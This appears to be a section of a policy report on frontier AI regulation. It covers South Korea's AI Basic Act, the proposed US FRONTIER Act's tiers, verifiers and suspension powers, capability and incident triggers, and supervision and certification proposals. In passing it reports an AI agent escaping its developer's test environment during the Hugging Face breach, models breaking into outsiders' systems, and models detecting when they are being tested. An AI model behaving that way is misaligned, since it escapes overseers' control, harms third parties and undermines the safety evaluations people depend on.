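South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, imposes binding duties on developers but almost no risk of a fine. Developers of very large AI systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and submit the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country for officials to contact. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation.

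The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, and said it would investigate during that time only in exceptional cases, such as a loss of life. The grace period gives companies time to learn the new law, but the first year will provide little evidence of whether they obey it.

| | EU | South Korea | Japan now | Japan's proposal |
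|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models carry safety duties | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | At least 10²⁶ operations, with further conditions | None | Highly capable models with some use in Japan; no figures yet |
| Must developers assess or reduce risks? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| What officials can order | Risk reduction, restriction or recall | An end to a violation, or its correction | Nothing | Safety measures |
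| Highest fine for a company with $30 billion in revenue | $900 million | About $20,000, after the grace period | None | About $628,000 |

South Korea's threshold matches California's, so it also misses capable models trained with less computation. The Korean fine would not deter any frontier developer, but a public order to stop breaking the law might.

### Governing companies based elsewhere

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so it is hard to attribute their behavior to EU or Japanese law. They also have to deal with California's law, the US government and their own customers. If a developer answered the Commission's questions but ignored the Japanese government's, either the threat of a fine or the size of the European market could explain the difference. The Commission's powers are also only four months old.

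Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample required developers by law to evaluate their models, and almost none of the official testing bodies could act on their findings. Japan's original choice was therefore ordinary for a country in its position, and the EU is the exception.

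Researchers disagree about whether the EU's rules protect people elsewhere. One argument summarised by Schwab and colleagues is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and produce the extra paperwork only for Europe, which costs little compared with building the model. The opposing argument is that the code of practice calls for safeguards in the model itself, and a separate European version would cost too much, so signatories will apply the European standard worldwide. Each argument is probably right about different duties. A risk report written for the AI Office does not protect a hospital in Osaka, but better protection of a model's weights makes theft less likely for everyone. The Commission has not yet published a case in which a company changed a model because of its findings.

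Countries could share information more easily than legal protection. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. LawAI points to this as a way for American officials to learn about incidents at American companies, and Japan could in principle use it too. Anthropic's proposal for a single report that every country accepts would be simpler still. Under either arrangement, Japan would benefit from keeping the right to ask its own questions. In October, for example, the Commission reportedly asked whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU, but it had no particular reason to ask about Japan.

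## The FRONTIER Act and other proposed triggers for binding rules

A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that brings a stricter rule into force when it is met. Japan's government plans to add penalties to its AI law after some companies refused to cooperate, but the law had not made refusal a trigger for penalties. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, goes further than any other bill towards setting a trigger. It would require companies to report to the government from the start, and would let the government suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

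Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face breach. One of the four, Erin Houchin, said an advanced system had just escaped its developer's test environment and called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

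### Duties that grow with the company

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier has all the duties of the one below it.

| Tier | Which companies | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report with each new model; reports of critical safety incidents |
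| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over the past 36 months | A public safety framework; an annual compliance audit; registration; confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion over the same period | A licensed verifier that keeps assessing whether the company's precautions are adequate |

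Much of this comes from the state laws, but a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. In California each company decides what its framework says. The fines would also be heavier, because each day of a violation would count separately. A large developer that went 90 days without a required framework could owe $90 million.

The federal bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly. In California, stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured, but the federal bill has no such condition. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified as a loss of control if OpenAI had trained the models with enough computation. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company might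 argue that an agent was never out of control if it left its test environment but stopped when told to.

The first report could be as short as California's, unless the under secretary required more by regulation. The bill gives the under secretary no subpoena power. After an incident at a very large developer, the under secretary could order an extra assessment and read the verifier's full report and the evidence behind it, which might have shown what OpenAI knew in May. With a smaller developer, officials would have little beyond what the company had sent them.

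A laboratory that raised billions of dollars from investors but sold nothing would only have to report incidents. It would not meet the revenue test for the upper tiers, and the public report is due only when a company makes a model available to others.

### Licensed verifiers

Under the bill, an auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework. A verifier also judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough, which no state law requires anyone to do. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

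That standard could permit a lot of danger. Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $50 billion and might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion (both invented figures). It would pass as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 5%, and a more useful model could pass with a higher chance. Nobody can estimate this probability accurately, and most of the people who would suffer the catastrophe would not share in the profits.

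A verification would go like this:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends the company and the Commerce Department a report on any weaknesses, with recommended corrections.
2. Within 14 days, the company tells the verifier what it will do about them.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the first report, the company sends Commerce its response with the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

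Verifiers would propose their own tests and methods when applying for a licence, so two of them might reach different verdicts on the same model, and a company would have a reason to hire the more lenient one. To counter this, a verifier would lose its licence under the bill if models it approved turned out to have inadequate precautions. It would keep the licence if it had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice, which gives it a good reason to record problems.

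The bill is weaker on consequences for the company. It penalizes a company that fails to hire a verifier, give the verifier access or file the reports, but not one that fails the assessment. The under secretary might be able to require some corrections by regulation. Without such a rule, a company could fail the assessment and change nothing without being fined.

Verification would also start slowly. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. The first assessments might therefore come 18 months or more after the bill became law.

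### The power to suspend a model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and could issue the order in two stages.

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| What the Secretary needs | A preliminary determination | A written finding with facts and reasons |
| The company's chance to respond | Notice and time to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent | A hearing beforehand, if the company asks for one |
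| Longest duration | 45 days | 90 days, renewable after a new finding |
| Who learns of it | Congress, within three days | Congress and the public, with redactions |
| Court review | Constitutional claims only | Expedited review in a federal court in Washington |

A company that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could spend ten years in prison.

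Anthropic would have been better off under this procedure in June than it was under export controls. The Secretary would have had to explain the danger and state the conditions for lifting the order. At a hearing, the government would have had to show Anthropic its evidence and prove its case. But a company has ten days to ask for a hearing and the Secretary has 30 days to decide, whereas the June controls lasted 18 days. An order that short could have ended before any hearing did, and no judge could have examined the evidence.

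The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop some improvised controls, but officials could still give a different reason, such as keeping the technology from China, and use export law as before.

The trigger is vague. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and catastrophic risk has nearly the same meaning as in California's SB 53. A Secretary could argue that any sufficiently dangerous model poses a present risk from the day it exists. A company would argue that the catastrophe must be imminent. Nobody would know which reading was right until a court reviewed the first final order.

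Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes a similar criticism of the emergency powers that California officials and members of Congress proposed in November. It asks what evidence would trigger a shutdown, who could order one and whether anyone had ever tested the procedure. The FRONTIER Act specifies who decides, but it doesn't require developers to build or rehearse a means of shutting a model down. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required this. A bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu would too, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

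Reports that could lead to a suspension would come mainly from the verifiers. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. At companies too small to need a verifier, nobody has this duty, although the Secretary could suspend their models too. The trigger allows the Secretary to act but never requires it, so it would help most when the government already knew of a danger and lacked only the authority to respond.

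### Objections from both sides

The bill grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and that one safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil society groups and labour all found reasons to oppose it.

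The FRONTIER Act's override covers fewer subjects but has no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. States could argue that the word "new" spares existing laws, but the sponsors intend otherwise. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. California's proposed power to shut down a dangerous model might survive because it is not on the list of forbidden subjects. However, a court could decide that it conflicts with the federal procedure.

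In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders with three minimum demands for any AI law. The FRONTIER Act would meet the demand for mandatory independent audits. It would partly meet the demand that the government, not companies, set safety standards, because officials would write the minimum requirements for frameworks but verifiers would choose their own tests. It would not meet the demand that states remain free to go further.

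The third demand matters more because the bill's computing threshold, the same as California's, would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. The under secretary is supposed to set thresholds that cover the developers who pose catastrophic risks, but may only raise them. If dangerous models continued to fall below the threshold, officials could not lower it, and states could not cover those models with their own disclosure laws.

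People who distrust regulation could also object that a large developer would have to file a statement about its ownership and pay a fee before it could build or run a frontier model. This isn't a licence, because officials could not reject the statement, but a later Congress could give them that power. The bill appeals to companies because it would create a single set of rules for the whole country. Competent enforcement is less certain, because the bill provides no money except the registration fees and the Secretary alone would choose the under secretary.

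House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Rival plans in Congress

Senate negotiators went further in September, in a draft that nobody outside the talks has seen. According to a Reuters account relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would override state laws.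 The negotiators include the Senate majority leader, John Thune, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, who wants government experts to help test the models. Who would run the tests was still in dispute.

A duty of care would close the gap in the FRONTIER Act between a bad assessment and an imminent catastrophe, because a careless company would already be breaking the law. But companies would have trouble knowing how careful to be until a regulator or court told them. The power to block a release could also be used sooner than a power to suspend, but as described, it would not cover a model that a developer used only internally.

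On November 19, House members Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer proposed keeping the stronger state laws. Their plan appears in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Illinois could keep its audits even if Congress chose weaker ones, and a state could respond to a gap in the federal law while Congress argued about it. Companies would not get the uniform rules that make federal legislation attractive to them. The plan is also only an outline, which is much further from becoming law than a bill.

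Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want binding rules without waiting for a trigger. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalize some existing AI systems. By then, Casar was describing a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

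The narrower ban would be hard to write because AI already writes most of Anthropic's internal code, and some of that code trains the next model. Legislators would still have to choose a trigger by specifying how much of the work AI may do before the ban applies.

### Capability thresholds

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the best-known case for choosing triggers in advance. An if-then commitment requires a developer to take certain precautions if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure customers could not easily get that help. People who disagree about whether such a model is coming can still agree on what to do if it arrives, and the precautions impose little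 burden until then. Many company safety frameworks work this way, and a legislature could make the same commitments binding.

The proposed triggers depend on somebody noticing that their conditions have been met. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and recent models can sometimes detect when they are being tested. Anthropic sensibly avoided this problem with Claude Opus 4 by adding safeguards without waiting for proof that the model needed them. A law could likewise require precautions unless the developer shows that its model is below the threshold. This would lead to false alarms, which are tolerable when the precaution is an extra filter but much harder to justify when it is a ban on release.

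The threshold also has to be low enough to give the government time to respond. Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can complete hacking tasks that would take an expert 100 hours, and the length of task that the best model can complete doubles every d months. A government that needs r months to respond has to set its threshold at 100 × 2^(−r/d) hours.

| Time the government needs | Threshold if job length doubles every 4 months | Threshold if it doubles every 2 months |
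|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 84 hours | 71 hours |
| 6 months | 35 hours | 13 hours |
| 18 months | 4 hours | 12 minutes |

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers might take about eighteen months to start work. If a government waited for models to reach a threshold before passing such a law, it would have to set the threshold low to allow for that delay, and few legislators would believe that a model limited to 12-minute tasks called for emergency legislation. If the government already had trained staff and the legal authority to act, it could set the threshold much closer to the point where models become dangerous.

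### Incidents and refusals

It is easier to agree that an incident has happened than that a capability exists. The FRONTIER Act and Newsom's executive order both followed the Hugging Face breach within about two months. But a catastrophe would come too late to be a useful trigger, so a law would have to react to smaller events.

None of the incident-reporting laws attaches a fixed consequence to a report. A law could, for instance, require a company whose models break into outsiders' systems twice in a year to have an independent expert approve its test environments before it runs another hacking test. But a company with good monitoring would find and report more incidents than a careless rival, and so reach the limit first. Counting only events that affect outsiders would help, because a victim can often confirm those, as Hugging Face did, even if the developer says nothing.

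Refusal to cooperate is the easiest trigger to observe. Officials know when a company has declined to hand over a model or left a question unanswered, and there are few enough frontier developers to track. A clause that turned a request into a legal duty after, say, 30 days without an answer would avoid most of the delay that occurred under both Japan's AI law and the American nanomaterials programme.

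Companies rarely refuse outright, however. OpenAI let outside investigators study the Hugging Face breach but limited them to 18 days of activity. So the clause would need to list what counts as cooperation, such as access to a model a certain number of days before its release. Because a refusal doesn't show that a model is dangerous, it is a good reason to compel a company to answer but a poor reason to stop development.

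### Faster AI research

The speed-up of AI research by AI is the hardest of these conditions to measure. It may also be the most important to detect early, because it shortens the time to respond to everything else. As the table shows, doubling the pace of progress lowers a six-month threshold from 35 hours to 13.

Anthropic's own threshold is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress. When Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, it relied on what it expected, not on what it had observed in current models.

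A legal trigger that required proof that Anthropic's pace had doubled would probably not have been met. METR's main estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier pace, and the lower bound of its confidence interval was 1.5. Anthropic could have used either number to contest a finding that its pace had doubled. If the law had required the lower bound to reach 2, the central estimate would have had to be about 2.5, assuming the same proportional uncertainty.

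Relying on expectations avoids this delay, and Anthropic deserves some credit for announcing that it had crossed a line instead of continuing to argue about the data. But a company's expectations make a poor legal test. A rival with the same evidence could expect slower progress, whether sincerely or for convenience, and stay below the threshold. To prove a violation, a government would have to show what the company's managers believed. A fairer rule would have an outside body make the forecast for every developer, using data that each had to provide. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that this is feasible, though METR needed access that Anthropic could have withheld.

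The consequence could be modest, such as monthly reports and closer inspection, and even a disputed estimate of 1.9 is a good reason to require these. Under the FRONTIER Act, a doubling of the pace of research would not trigger anything by itself, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, like California's, does not mention it.

### Supervision

All these triggers require legislators to predict which facts will matter. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the think tank GovAI, Wills argues for leaving more to the judgement of officials. Wills defines supervision as the power to gather information from a company combined with discretion over how to act on it. Bank supervisors, for example, read internal documents, interview employees at every level, look at new products before they go to market and require changes when something worries them.

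An AI law would bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model above a set amount of computation, unless they had submitted to supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports and could then ask for more information or sit in on internal meetings. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. They would also see models that a company used internally, and could give hospitals and other critical institutions time to adapt before a new capability became widely available.

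Supervision suits a technology with uncertain dangers because officials can respond to dangers that legislators did not foresee. It would also combine inside access with authority, which were separate in 2026. METR had employees inside Anthropic but no authority, and the Commerce Department used its authority to act against Fable 5 without giving Anthropic specific details.

Wills acknowledges that supervisors may act arbitrarily, or grow too close to companies that could offer them much higher salaries. Companies may also not know how to comply, the scope of supervision may spread, and the information that supervisors hold would attract hackers. The treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 makes arbitrary action the most pressing of these worries in the United States, where officials already have wide discretion and publish little about how they use it. Supervision would be much less troubling if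 supervisors had to give written reasons for their decisions and courts could review those decisions quickly. The FRONTIER Act has some of these protections for final orders, and a supervision law could borrow them.

The proposal's ban on unsupervised training would also restrict companies from the first day, even if the supervisors start by asking only for reports. Wills nevertheless presents supervision as a way to hold off on rigid rules. A government could partly address this objection by guaranteeing that any company may train a model once it has registered, and by requiring supervisors to justify each further step.

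### Private certification

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government authorise and oversee private organisations that would certify developers. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that met a certifier's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that their customers caused by misusing their models. The government could withdraw its authorisation from a negligent certifier, and the developers it had certified would then lose their protection.

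Private certifiers could pay engineers more than a government can and update their standards without waiting for a legislature. Competition might also lead them to cheaper ways of checking the same thing. The usual worry is that certifiers would compete by being lenient. Ball argues that developers would avoid a careless certifier because they would lose their legal protection if it failed. This deterrent works only if the government notices the carelessness before a disaster, so the government would still need its own experts.

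Like Ball's proposal, the FRONTIER Act relies on licensed private experts, but it requires the largest developers to hire one as a verifier and gives legal protection to the verifier instead of the developer. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, while the developer remains liable as before. This is better for victims than Ball's proposal. A developer that already fears lawsuits also has more reason to act on a verifier's advice.

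Ball's incentive is weak against the worst outcomes. Protection from lawsuits is valuable to a company that expects to be sued for an ordinary amount. But a catastrophe could cost far more than any developer owns, and the threat of liability stops growing once damages exceed what the company has. A company that thought its legal risk was small could also stay out, as most makers of nanomaterials did.

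### Regulating companies instead of models

Whichever design a government prefers, it has to decide whom the rules cover. Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the duties should depend on the company and not on the size of a particular model. They suggested that the test could be how much a company spends on AI research and development. They expected training computation to become a worse guide to capability, and it has. They also pointed out that many of the risks come from what a company does as a whole, including how it protects its secrets and uses its unreleased models.

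Officials can check spending more easily than computation because companies already keep audited accounts, and publicly traded companies must publish them. Under a spending trigger, officials would not need to decide when a modified model had become a new one, and a start-up or university would be exempt without having to count operations.

The FRONTIER Act uses spending to separate its tiers, but a company enters the lowest tier only by training a model above the computing threshold. A developer that spent $12 billion and trained every model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore have no duties under the bill, whereas a pure spending test would cover all its models.

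A spending test could miss dangerous models too, because a company might build one cheaply. DeepSeek's inexpensive training run suggests this is possible, although the company's total spending was certainly higher. Unless the law limited the test to general-purpose AI, it would also cover a carmaker that spent billions on self-driving software and posed none of the dangers in question. A law could cover any company that met a test based on either spending on general-purpose AI or training computation, and let officials add a developer whose model performed as well as those already covered. The European Commission already has a similar power to add individual models.
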